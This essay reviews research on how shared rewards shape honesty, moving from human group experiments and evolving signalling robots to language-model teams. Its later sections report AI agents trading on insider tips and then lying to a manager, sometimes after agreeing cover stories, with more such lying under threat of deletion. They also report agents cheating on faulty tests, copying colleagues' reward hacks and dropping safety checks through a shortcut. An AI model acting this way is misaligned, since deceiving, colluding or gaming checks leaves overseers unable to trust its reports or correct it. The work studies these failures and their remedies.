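Experiments with people give little support to the idea that loyalty to one's own group brings hostility to others. In *Parochial reciprocity*, Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023) had 973 supporters of the US Democratic Party play a game in teams of three against teams of Republicans. Each player had 100 units to divide. A unit was worth 1 to a player who kept it, or 0.5 to each of the three team members if given to the team. Players could also spend a unit to give their team the same benefit and take 0.5 from each member of the other team.

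On average, players kept 44 units, gave 36 to their team without hurting the Republicans, and gave 19 in the way that also hurt them. Players who put more value on fellow Democrats' welfare did not do more harm. Players did more harm when the other team could hurt theirs (22 units, compared with 17 when it could not), and the best predictor of harm was a player's belief that teammates would also do harm.

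The players who cared more about their own side also tended to care more about the other, with a correlation of 0.52. This suggests a single disposition, though part of the correlation may come from the method. Böhm and colleagues point out that a purely selfish person gives nothing to either side and so appears to treat them equally. To avoid this, they also asked people to divide money between a member of their own group and an outsider, with nothing for themselves. Across their five studies, 43% of the results combined concern for others with equal treatment of both sides, and 14% combined it with mild favouritism. This still suggests most people who care about others do not care only about their own group. But the same people favoured their own group more against some outsiders than against others, so equal treatment of one out-group does not guarantee equal treatment of another.

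An agent doesn't need to be hostile to a human to lie to one. Böhm and colleagues describe a person's preferences with the formula

$$u=x+\alpha x_i+\gamma x_o,$$

where $x$ is the person's own payoff, $x_i$ is the payoff of a member of the in-group and $x_o$ that of a member of the out-group. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ measure how much the person cares about each. They call a negative $\gamma$ "outgroup hate" and a $\gamma$ of zero "outgroup neglect". A plain team reward for AI agents sets $\alpha$ to 1 and, if humans are outside the team, $\gamma$ to 0. Such an agent has no reason to harm people for its own sake, but its reward favours any lie that brings its team even a little.

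The food game shows how loyalty can make this worse. If the receiver is a human, the sender tells the truth when $4\gamma>2$. Now suppose that a lie also brings each of four teammates 1 point. Truth then requires

$$4\gamma>2+4\alpha.$$

A sender that gives its teammates no weight still needs a $\gamma$ above 0.5 to be honest with the human. If it weighs each teammate's points as heavily as its own, it needs a $\gamma$ above 1.5, which means valuing the human's points more than its own. Greater loyalty to teammates therefore makes the sender harder to keep honest, even though it has no hostile preferences.

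Böhm and colleagues found something similar among 193 fans of two rival German football clubs, Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04. In their game, fans could help their own side only by giving to a pool that took money from the other. Fans gave more if they cared more about others on their own side, and also if they favoured their side more strongly over its rival. The Democrats, by contrast, had a harmless way to help their team and mostly used it. People do hold back to some extent, though. In *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups* (Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues, 2018), participants cooperated less with their own group if this hurt outsiders, which would not happen if $\gamma$ were zero.

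### Partners who lie together

None of those games involved lying. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, tested whether people who share a payoff lie together. They paired players who could not see each other. The first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second heard that number, then rolled in private and reported a number too. If the two reports matched, each player could earn that number of euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds, and the computer picked one round at random to pay out.

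Honest pairs would have reported matching rolls in about one round in six. The actual pairs reported about five times as many matches, and some reported a match in every round. The experimenters, who were outside the group, paid for these lies. Pairs lied more than people who rolled and reported alone. When Weisel and Shalvi changed the payments so that the two players no longer gained together, blatant lying became less common, and it made almost no difference whose payment they changed.

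According to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (2026), Wouda and colleagues repeated the version with shared pay and found the same pattern but a smaller effect, which they attributed partly to differences between the participants. It is less clear that loyalty to the partner causes the lying, and the money alone may explain much of it. In *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (2023), an oath to be honest reduced lying, but commitment to another person made no difference.

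Either explanation is a problem for team reward, which ties agents' payoffs together as the shared payment did. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats collusion, meaning cooperation that people do not want, as one of three main ways multi-agent systems can fail. One concern is that AI systems could collude in safety schemes that set them against each other.

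The dice game is weaker evidence about honesty within the pair. If the first player rolls a two and reports a six, the second player may well recognize the lie and be glad of it, so the players don't have to be honest with each other to cooperate. The experiment shows that a shared reward can make people less honest with an outsider, but not that learning to be honest with a partner has this effect.

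But trust between partners can make collusion easier. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* (2020) describes a bribery game by Abbink in which people who kept the same partner throughout bribed more than people who got a new one each round. Repeated dealings, which gave the sender in the food game a reason to tell its partner the truth, seem to have helped people in this game cheat everyone else.

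Shalvi and De Dreu (2014), in *Oxytocin promotes group-serving dishonesty*, looked for a biological basis for lying on behalf of a group. They gave 60 men a nasal spray containing either oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, or a placebo. The men predicted coin tosses in private and reported how many they had got right. Those who had taken oxytocin lied more when the money went to their group, but not when they alone would benefit. This would fit the fourth view very well, but the sample was small and findings from oxytocin sprays have often failed to replicate. In the best-known experiment of this kind, oxytocin had made people more trusting, but Declerck and colleagues (2020) repeated it with far more participants and did not find the overall effect.

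### Honesty towards strangers

If human honesty stopped at the edge of the group, few people would return a stranger's wallet. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, museums and other places in 40 countries. Each wallet was a clear case containing business cards with the owner's name and email address. The researchers then checked whether the employee who accepted it wrote to the owner.

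Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those that held the equivalent of about \$13. In three countries, some wallets held about \$94, and the reporting rate there rose from 46% with no money to 61% with \$13 and 72% with \$94. People who cared only about gain would have reported fewer wallets as the sum rose. Employees also reported wallets more often when they held a key, which was useful only to the owner, so concern for the owner seems to have been part of the reason.

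The rates varied greatly between countries, and the measure may have made some countries look less honest than they are. Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and got a similarly low rate of emails. But they also checked whether they could recover the wallets, and this showed much more honesty, because many employees had kept a wallet safe without emailing anyone.

The owners were strangers who appeared to be compatriots, because the researchers gave them names common in each country and put a shopping list in the local language in each wallet. The wallet study shows that human honesty can extend to millions of people whom the honest person will never meet. But Romano and colleagues (2021) found that people in 42 nations tended to cooperate more with compatriots than with foreigners, so the honest person may not see all of those millions as outsiders.

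Comparisons between societies suggest that honesty among relatives does not automatically extend to strangers, and that the conditions that help relatives rely on each other may even reduce honesty with everyone else. Enke (2019), in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, found that societies with a history of close-knit extended families tend to value loyalty to the community, while those with looser family ties tend to have more universal moral values. Schulz, Henrich and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, used United Nations diplomats' unpaid parking tickets in New York as one measure of how people treat strangers. Diplomats from countries with stronger kinship ties had more unpaid tickets.

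Trade may help extend honesty beyond the group. In 15 societies ranging from foragers to city dwellers, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) found that people who bought more of their food in markets made fairer offers to anonymous partners in games with real money. The games measured fairness rather than honesty, but trade would encourage both, because a trader who cheats strangers loses customers to one who doesn't. Agents trained only with each other have no such reason to be honest with people.

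These comparisons are all correlations, and neighbouring countries share so much history that they are hardly independent evidence. Loose family ties, markets, wealth and working courts also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them makes people honest with strangers.

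## Whether changing what is selected changes how honestly agents signal

Researchers can breed some robot populations in groups of clones and others in groups of unrelated robots, keep everything else the same, and compare the signals that evolve. They can't vary a country's family ties in this way to see how honesty changes. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, varied both relatedness and the level of selection. Their study is the most direct test of the claims that group selection and relatedness favour honesty.

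### Foraging robots with a blue light

The robots searched for food in a square arena three metres wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off the same red light, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. In each one-minute trial, a robot gained a point for every 50 milliseconds it spent at the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds at the poison.

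Each robot could also switch on a ring of blue light that the others could see. Lighting up did not directly reduce a robot's score, but it could attract other robots. Only eight of the ten robots in a colony could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away from it.

A small neural network with 30 connections controlled each robot's two tracks and its light. The robots did not learn during their lives. The connection strengths started random and evolved over 500 generations, in simulated populations of 100 colonies with ten robots each. Afterwards the researchers loaded evolved networks into real robots, which behaved the same way.

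Each colony had either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents of the next generation were either the best 20% of robots, whatever colony they came from, or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times, then repeated them with the blue lights disabled to measure how much signalling helped.

| Colony members | Selected as parents | Signals that evolved | Score compared with disabled lights |
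|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Light near food, or light near poison | Higher |
| Clones | Best robots | Light near food, or weaker light near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Light near food, or weaker light near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best robots | Light away from food | Lower |

*The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009), a doctoral thesis on these robots, reports gains of 7% to 17% in the first three treatments and a loss of 4.7% in the fourth. So either clones or colony selection alone was enough to make signals useful.

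The two treatments with clones are not fully independent, because clones in the same colony differ in score only through luck, such as where they start. Choosing the best robots is therefore nearly the same as choosing the best colonies. The treatment with unrelated robots and colony selection is more informative, because it shows that robots can evolve to help unrelated robots find food. Small chance differences between colonies of unrelated robots can be enough for useful signals to spread, according to the Price equation.

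Robot clones under colony selection evolved two opposite codes. In 12 populations, robots lit up near food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near poison, and in seven of those they also avoided blue light. Populations with the food code scored about 30% higher, but none switched codes in the last 200 generations. A robot that switched alone would have misled the others and misread their signals. In the other two treatments with useful signals, robots that used the poison code lit up only about a fifth of the time at the poison, compared with 82% among the clones under colony selection. Four of those populations switched to the food code, presumably because they had less to lose by abandoning a signal they rarely gave.

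### Light that led away from food

Unrelated robots selected by their own scores tended to light up far from food in all 20 runs. In 17 of those runs, the other robots still approached the blue light, although one would expect them to learn to avoid it or at least ignore it.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, made robots switch their lights on and off at random and found that the lights still came to show where food was, although no robot had evolved to signal it. This happened because the robots soon evolved to find the food and stay there, so most of the blue light came from the crowd around it. From the third generation on, the light was brighter near food than elsewhere, and after the ninth generation robots reliably approached the light.

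Once the robots' use of light could evolve, those at the food did better if they stayed dark, because each newcomer might push them away. But by then the population had already evolved to follow blue light.

This also helps explain how signalling can begin. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* points out that a signal and the response to it have to evolve together, since either one alone may be useless or harmful. In simulations of the Sir Philip Sidney game, even clones often failed to evolve both together. The robots had an easier start because the crowd at the food was already worth responding to.

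Mitri's thesis concluded that robots emitting light away from food were concealing information, revising Floreano and colleagues' earlier description of this as a deceptive strategy. Concealment seems the better description because the robots with the highest average scores were slightly attracted to blue light. If the light had been misleading on balance, avoiding it would have worked better. But robots that ignored it did about as well, so it cannot have given them much information.

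It is harder to explain why these colonies did worse than colonies without lights. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots that approached or avoided blue light most strongly. These robots scored almost nothing, but so few can lower the average by only about 2%, roughly half the loss. The rest may come from small mistakes by many robots that followed a nearly useless signal.

### Mixed colonies learn slowly

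With the blue lights disabled, so that no robot could signal, clones under colony selection found food best and unrelated robots under colony selection did worst. The difference came from how efficiently each method picked out good foragers, not from honesty.

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) explain in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* that selecting teams of unrelated robots discards some good robots and keeps some bad ones, because a good robot may be in a bad team and a bad robot in a good one. For example, if the abilities of ten unrelated robots vary independently and add up to their team's score, the correlation between one robot's ability and that score is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. Keeping the best fifth of teams then improves the average robot only about a third as much per generation as keeping the best fifth of robots. In a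 team of clones, the correlation is 1 because all the members are equally good.

Waibel and colleagues tested the same four combinations on robots that carried tokens to a target area. A robot could move a small token alone and got the point for it. A large token needed at least two robots, but every member of the team got a point, whether or not it had helped. When both kinds were available, unrelated robots selected individually collected most of the small tokens and very few large ones. Unrelated robots selected by team collected a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. Team selection made them more cooperative, but their total score was no higher. In a version with only small tokens, where cooperation was unnecessary, the unrelated robots selected by team did worse than robots in every other treatment.

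Scoring mixed teams can therefore make agents more helpful to each other while slowing their improvement at everything else. Clone teams avoid this problem, but a population of them contains only a tenth as many different networks. In the version with small tokens, unrelated robots selected individually did best, but their lead disappeared when the researchers equalized the number of networks and the number of trials per network.

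### How much a signal tells its receivers

The 2007 experiment compared only clones with strangers. *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested five levels of relatedness: 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1. Relatedness here is the chance that a robot seeing a signal is a clone of the sender. The researchers set it by varying the proportion of clones in each group of eight robots, so a group of seven clones and one stranger has a relatedness of 0.75. They evolved 30 separate populations at each level and always selected the best individuals.

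They also needed a way to measure reliability. At each moment before a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its view from the most blue light to the least, and noted which quarter the food was in. Let $w_1$ be the share of moments when the food was in the quarter with the most blue light, $w_2$ the share when it was in the next brightest, and so on. The uncertainty about where the food is, called entropy, is

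$$H=-\sum_{q=1}^{4}w_q\ln w_q.$$

Entropy is largest when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, which gives $H=\ln 4\approx1.39$. The reliability index is the share of this maximum uncertainty that the light removes:

$$R=\frac{\ln 4-H}{\ln 4}.$$

| Share of moments with food in each quarter, brightest first | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 |
| 52%, 16%, 16%, 16% | 0.12 |
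| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.32 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 1 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 1 |

The last row shows a light that is always dimmest in the direction of the food. Like the earlier sender that always pointed to the wrong box, it is perfectly reliable, so the index can't distinguish it from a helpful light. The index measures what a receiver could learn from the signal, whether or not any receiver does.

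Reliability clearly rose with relatedness (the correlation was 0.58 across the populations), but relatedness accounts for only about a third of the variation in reliability. Populations with the same relatedness often ended up with quite different signals, so a developer who ran the same training setup twice might get more honest agents from one run than from the other.

The correlation between reliability and foraging performance was even higher, at 0.84. Part of this correlation may exist because good foraging makes signals more reliable. Robots that are good at finding food gather around it, so their lights mark its location even if they flash at random. A control experiment gives better evidence that signals mattered. When the researchers made robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer correlated significantly with performance.

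The comparison with blind robots also shows that unrelated robots actively hid the food. In groups without relatives, robots that could see blue light evolved less reliable signals than robots that couldn't. The blind robots had no reason to hide the food, because none of them could follow the others' lights. Groups with a relatedness of 0.75 performed about as well as groups of clones, so including one unrelated robot with seven clones did no measurable harm.

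How often robots lit up was a poor indicator of how reliable they were, and it had almost no correlation with relatedness. Populations that lit up more often performed worse when the robots were unrelated but much better when they were clones. Counting the messages that AI agents exchange would likewise be a poor way to tell whether the messages help anyone.

Mitri and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time deducting a little from a robot's score for every moment its light was on. Signals were again more reliable among more closely related robots. But the deduction was the same wherever a robot lit up, so the result does not test the view that honesty requires a penalty on lying.

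### Why the robots never went completely dark

In the 2009 experiment, unrelated robots had an incentive to stop revealing where the food was, but they never stopped completely. Mitri and colleagues measured information in nearly the same way as the reliability index, except that they also counted moments when a robot saw no blue light. Information peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell steeply for 30 generations. Attraction to blue light peaked later, in generation 36, then fell until about generation 200 and settled at a low level above zero.

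Their explanation is that concealment weakens the selection that produced it. A robot that lights up at the food loses points only if others follow the light. If the others' attraction to blue light is $a$ and the harm from the resulting crowd is $k$ times that attraction, staying dark avoids about $ak$ of harm. As the light becomes less informative, robots evolve to follow it less, so $a$ and the advantage of staying dark both shrink. Eventually the advantage is too small for selection to remove all the mutations that switch lights back on.

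The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Selection against lighting up at the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, as the explanation predicts, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was statistically significant in 11 of 20 populations. The researchers also cut the mutation rate to a hundredth from generation 250 on. Robots then lit up near food a third less often, but the light remained just as informative. Fewer mutations had made the robots better foragers, so more of them gathered at the food, which made up for their lighting up less often.

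The robots also varied more than the averages show. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up near food, but 11.2% did so for more than half of the time they spent there. About a third avoided blue light, while more than a third were at least twice as attracted to it as the average robot. Someone who tested a single robot could easily reach the wrong conclusion about its population.

The robots kept leaking information they would have done better to hide, which is encouraging for people who want to monitor AI agents. But the leak lasted partly because the other robots made so little use of it. If a developer started using such a leak to penalize agents, the agents would again benefit from hiding it.

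### Negotiators with selfish or shared rewards

The clones' reliable signals are weak evidence about self-play, because evolution selected whole networks, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning favoured lying in the food game, even between copies. A better test for agents that learn from reward is to vary $g$, the weight an agent's reward gives to its partner's score.

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) compared $g=0$ with $g=1$. Two neural networks had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each was given its own value for each type of item but not its partner's. They took turns making proposals, and either could end the negotiation by accepting the other's latest one. If they ran out of turns, neither got anything. They could also send non-binding messages made of symbols with no initial meaning. In one condition, each network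 received only its partner's messages, so it had to accept or reject proposals without seeing them.

| What the agents could see | Own reward only ($g=0$) | Sum of both rewards ($g=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the partner | 77% | 95% |
| Free messages | 75% | 99% |
| Free messages and proposals | 87% | 92% |

The figures are shares of the highest total the two agents could have reached together. Selfish agents did no better with free messages than with no communication. Their messages were mostly one repeated symbol, and they randomly alternated in claiming all the items. They learned to negotiate when they could see each other's proposals, which were binding once accepted.

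Agents that shared their rewards used free messages to reach an almost perfect division. But they already scored 95% without communicating, so most of their advantage came from sharing rewards and only a little from talking.

Cao and colleagues conclude that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. Comparing agents that have no shared interest in the reward with agents whose interests are fully shared can't support a conclusion that strong. In the earlier example of agents allocating computing time, three believable reports were still possible despite a moderate conflict of interest. Cao and colleagues also suspect that their selfish agents failed partly because each game was a single encounter. In repeated games, an agent could punish a partner whose messages did not match its proposals.

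Neither the selfish negotiators nor the unrelated robots became fluent liars. Their signals lost most or all of their value because the receivers were also adapting and had little reason to keep trusting bad information. By contrast, the bidding contests between language models, in which the client never learned to doubt the bidders, produced falsehoods in nearly every session. Agents trained against wary partners might therefore learn to say little of use to each other and still be capable of lying to a more trusting audience, as people who cannot check an answer often are.

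### What later work on learned communication added

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found that agents in experiments like these can send messages that predict their own next actions but have no effect on the other agent. This happened in some cases when they trained agents on simple games where sending messages carried no penalty. They distinguish positive signalling, where messages carry information about what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. Most of the measures they reviewed detected only positive signalling.

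The reliability index has the same limitation, but Floreano and colleagues separately tested whether the robots responded to each other's lights. They placed each robot half a metre from a stationary robot with its light on and checked whether the first robot moved closer or further away. The experiments with disabled lights and blind robots then showed whether the response affected performance. To test whether AI agents inform each other, a developer could similarly change or block their messages and see what the receivers do.

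Researchers have since studied settings with more conflict. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) includes work on adversarial communication and on the social deduction game Werewolf. In robotics, *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* still treats the alignment of individual and group interests as central to how well a swarm does what its designer wants.

### Selecting motives instead of behaviour

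A developer can also let agents pursue their own rewards and use selection to shape what they find rewarding. Wang and colleagues did this by evolving the shared reward network described earlier based on the group's total score.

Cooperation also emerged when the researchers gave each agent its own reward network but grouped cooperative agents together. In the game Cleanup, they ranked agents by how many steps they had spent cleaning in the last episode, and in Harvest by how far their earnings fell below the group's average. Agents did not report these figures themselves, so they could not lie about them. Wang and colleagues point out that such honest signals are not normally available, which is why they developed the shared reward network.

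They also tried giving the reward networks either the reward each of the other players had recently received or the reward each player's own network expected it to receive. The version based on expectations was generally worse and less stable, probably because agents first had to learn to predict their rewards well. Using expectations is closer to asking agents about their inner states, but the system read the estimates directly, so agents could not deliberately misreport them.

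The agents evolved motives suited to each game. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. Harvest seemed to need a more complex motive that also kept players from taking too many apples. In both games, the reward network received information only about the five players, so concern for an outsider could not have evolved however the researchers scored the group.

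### An audience the robots could not choose

The experiments largely establish that, for agents as simple as these robots, changing what is selected can change how reliably they signal, even when the developer doesn't reward reliable signals directly. The result fits both Hamilton's rule and group selection, as well as the pessimists' prediction that unrelated agents scored individually will not share information when sharing it hurts them.

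This work did not test the pessimists' remedy. The robots could not remember or recognise one another, so none could build a reputation or punish a robot that had misled it. Floreano and colleagues note that humans communicate cooperatively with non-relatives, and suggest that reciprocity and reputation may be why. Because the robots' networks were so small, the results also concern only the reliability of signals, not honesty in the fuller sense.

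Parochial honesty was impossible in this setup because every robot in the arena could see a blue light. Even in the mixed groups, a sender could not show the light to clones while hiding it from strangers, so it had to be equally reliable towards everyone. Agents that send separate messages to named recipients could be honest with some and not others, and there is some evidence that agents use information about who they are dealing with. Cao and colleagues ran another experiment in which one agent negotiated with a community of partners that differed in how much they cared about others' rewards, and being able to identify the partner helped.

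The robots also never met an outsider. An outsider in a colony that used the food code could have followed the light to the food as easily as a member could. But a robot from a population with the food code would have driven towards the poison in a colony that used the poison code, because blue light signalled food in its own population. That colony's signals were still reliable and helped every member, and no robot had evolved to mislead strangers.

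## Whether language-model teams become honest or cover for each other

Language models can tell one listener the truth and another a lie, which the robots could not do. They also start with habits learned from human text, so a team of them may be honest or dishonest before any team training. Many experiments put finished models together and keep their weights fixed, so any change in behaviour comes from what the models read while they work. Researchers can learn what a team reward selects for only by training a team on it, as a group at Google DeepMind did in 2025.

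### Three copies with one score

Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, built teams of three copies of the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. One copy, the asker, received a factual question. It couldn't search for information itself, but it could pass the question to two helpers. One helper could search Wikipedia and the other PubMed, a database of medical research. Each helper could reply from memory or search first, and had to mark its reply as either an answer or a hedge, meaning a guess it was unsure of. The asker read both replies and gave the team's final answer.

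The whole team received one reward, the accuracy of the final answer minus a small penalty for each search. Helpers received no direct reward for hedging at the right moment. For each question, the researchers ran the team 32 times and grouped the runs by which agents searched, answered and hedged. They found the pattern with the highest average reward and trained the shared weights on the best run that followed it. Using the average made them less likely to train the model on a lucky guess. The procedure selects whole conversations, much as Muir selected whole cages of hens.

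A helper that sounds too confident lowers the team's score. Suppose the PubMed helper would find the answer to a medical question 80% of the time and the Wikipedia helper 30% of the time. If both search and reply with confidence, an asker that picks between them at random is right 55% of the time. If the Wikipedia helper hedges, the asker can take the PubMed helper's reply and be right 80% of the time. Before training, Gemma already passed on the confident reply in 80% of runs when it received one answer and one hedge.

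The researchers then tested the model without letting it ask anyone. Before training, it had searched on nearly every question, even when its search tool didn't suit the subject. Afterwards it searched on 10% to 48% of questions, depending on the tool and the subject. With only PubMed to search, its score on general questions about obscure topics rose from 0.11 to 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answer. But searching less hurt the model on one set of questions unlike those in training, where its score with Wikipedia fell from 0.52 to 0.43.

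When the model replied from memory, its choice to answer or hedge also became a much better predictor of whether it was right. It did almost as well on this measure as a model the researchers had trained directly to hedge on questions it got wrong.

### Calibration without temptation

The model learned calibration, meaning that its expressed confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration is part of honesty, because a model that presents a guess as a fact misrepresents what it knows. But no helper in this game could gain by misleading the asker, so the training could not teach agents to stay honest when a lie would benefit them. The robot clones, whose lights were reliable, also had nothing to gain by misleading each other.

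The transfer to working alone is less surprising given that the model received the same kind of prompt alone as it did as a helper, a question with no mention of who had asked it. This fits the argument that honesty among agents can extend to humans if agents can't tell whether they are talking to an agent or a human. However, no humans took part, and a program scored the answers. The experiment also doesn't show how the model would behave in an ordinary chat, where it could tell that it was talking to a person and wouldn't have to label its guesses.

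Rewarding models individually seems to have the opposite effect from rewarding them as a team. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on each bargainer's own payoff made a language model more deceptive, although the training did not reward deception itself. This study and the team-reward study used different tasks, so they are not a controlled comparison.

### When a team can do without the signal

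Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the training but told the asker which helper had sent each reply. The model's hedges became much less informative. An asker that is told a reply comes from the PubMed helper can learn to rely on it for medical questions however confident it sounds. The helper's hedges then no longer affect the score, so the team reward stops favouring truthful ones.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, found a more extreme case. Two agents each had to choose from a list of options, one of which was secretly unsafe. Only the other agent could check which one it was and then post a warning. Checking reduced the score, and the agent that checked gave up the chance to earn points on a task of its own. Malenfant had models review their attempts and rewrite their own instructions to raise the score for the whole game. With Muse Spark 1.1, the share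 of games in which both agents chose correctly rose from 22% to 100%, but the rate at which agents checked for dangers on each other's behalf fell from 51% to 0.3%.

The agents had found a shortcut. In the games they practised on, the option that looked most valuable was always the unsafe one, so they could avoid it. When Malenfant changed which option was unsafe, their success rate fell to 12.5% in one version and to zero in another. No agent had said anything false, but a developer who looked only at the team's score in the practice games would have concluded that the agents were keeping each other well informed.

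### Insider trading by one agent and by three

In both of those games, only team members relied on the agents' messages. *When Agents Collude* adds a manager outside the team. Its agents are already-trained models that manage an investment firm's portfolio. Public information suggests holding one company's shares, but a private tip reveals that the company is about to merge, and trading on the tip would be illegal. After any trade, the agents report their reasons to the manager, who later asks directly whether they knew about the merger in advance. The manager is a scripted character, and no prompt tells the agents to trade on the tip or to hide it.

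In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In others, one agent gathered information, a second recommended a strategy, and a third made the decision and wrote the report. The researchers ran 14,000 trials of each arrangement, using seven fairly old open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They varied the pressure on the agents and gave them instructions ranging from ethical to ruthless. Another model judged the results, and a human who checked 700 transcripts agreed with it every time.

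| | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, among runs with a trade | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the lie when asked, among runs with a false report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Traded, hid it and kept up the lie, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The figure in the last row doubles almost entirely because teams traded more often. Nearly all the agents lied once they had something to hide. If teams had traded only as often as single agents but still lied as readily as they did, they would have kept up a lie in about 32% of all runs. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that teams take more improper actions, and weaker evidence that working in a team makes a model less honest about them.

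The largest difference came when the firm threatened layoffs and the agents faced possible deletion. With instructions to be honest and obey the law, single agents kept up a lie in 9% of runs under this threat, while teams did so in 80%. The reason is unclear, but by the time the third agent has to decide, one colleague has passed on the tip and another may have recommended using it, so trading may look like accepted practice. Giving a single agent the same recommendation in a memo would help test this. Whether the agents talk freely or take turns seems to matter less. Three copies of one Llama model kept up a lie in 78% of runs under this threat when they discussed the trade freely and in 85% when each passed its work to the next, compared with 24% when one copy worked alone.

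In some transcripts, the agents agreed on a cover story. Three copies of Gemma privately agreed to deny everything, then told the manager that the merger was a complete surprise. A DeepSeek team agreed to say that it had traded only after the announcement. These agents were open with each other about the tip and their plan to lie. This is what parochial honesty would look like, but nobody had selected these teams for loyalty. Their weights were the same whether they worked alone or together, and people who share a payoff also lie together without any special training.

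### Honesty lessons from unrelated conversations

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 examples of honesty unrelated to trading. Some showed a model disclosing a harmful instruction it had received, and others showed a model admitting to an earlier lie. The fine-tuning cut persistent deception by teams from 62% of runs to 30%.

A second step used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's predictions. The teacher was a small model that had been through the honesty training, and the student was usually a larger model from the same family. The student wrote its own replies to new prompts. At each point, the researchers compared the probabilities that the student and the teacher gave to every possible next word or piece of a word, $v$, and trained the student to reduce

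$$\sum_v \pi_S(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)},$$

where $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities. The sum is large when the student favours words that the teacher considers unlikely. Since the student writes the text, it gets corrections at the points where its own replies start to go wrong.

| Runs with persistent deception | One agent | Team | Team told to be ethical but threatened with deletion |
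|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 62% | 80% |
| After honesty examples | 16% | 30% | 12% |
| After distillation as well | 6% | 15% | 3% |

More examples alone would probably not have had this effect. With the smallest Llama model under threat of deletion, nearly doubling the number of examples lowered the team's rate only from 28% to 26%, while distillation lowered it to 7%.

Much of the improvement came from agents no longer making the trade. After the honesty examples, teams traded in 37% of runs and kept up a lie in 30%, so about four-fifths of the teams that still traded kept up a lie. Distillation also made agents more honest about the trades they did make. Among teams told to maximise profit and threatened with deletion, 94% of those that traded kept up the lie before any training, compared with 58% after both steps. Under the same threat, teams without ethical instructions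 still kept up a lie in 35% to 37% of all runs after the full training.

Both steps trained one model at a time to be honest, without training agents together or selecting teams by their results, and some of that honesty carried over to groups. For a developer who wants honest teams, this more direct approach already has better evidence than relying on competition between groups to produce honesty.

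### Copying a colleague's cheat

The trading study can't show whether one agent's conduct changes another's, because all three work on the same decision. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The rules allowed the agent to submit the correct code anyway or report the fault, but forbade code that recognised the test and returned the output needed to pass. Such code misleads anyone who takes a passed test as a sign that the program works.

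When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their colleagues' submissions. After an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some teams had begun cheating while the record was still empty, at a rate of 33%. Vaid traced this to a single sentence in the instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

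Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from copying them. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. This is a problem for the idea that reputation keeps agents honest, because agents can learn how to cheat from a bad report about another agent. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both signals permission and shows a method that works. The experiments support both explanations. Agents copied much more when the record listed the cheat as approved, but most also copied a cheat listed as rejected.

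Warnings worked better when they came early. After an honest agent gave a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not yet contain a verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if the record showed that it had already been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after the first cheat, the cheating rate was 30% if the honest agents stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings.

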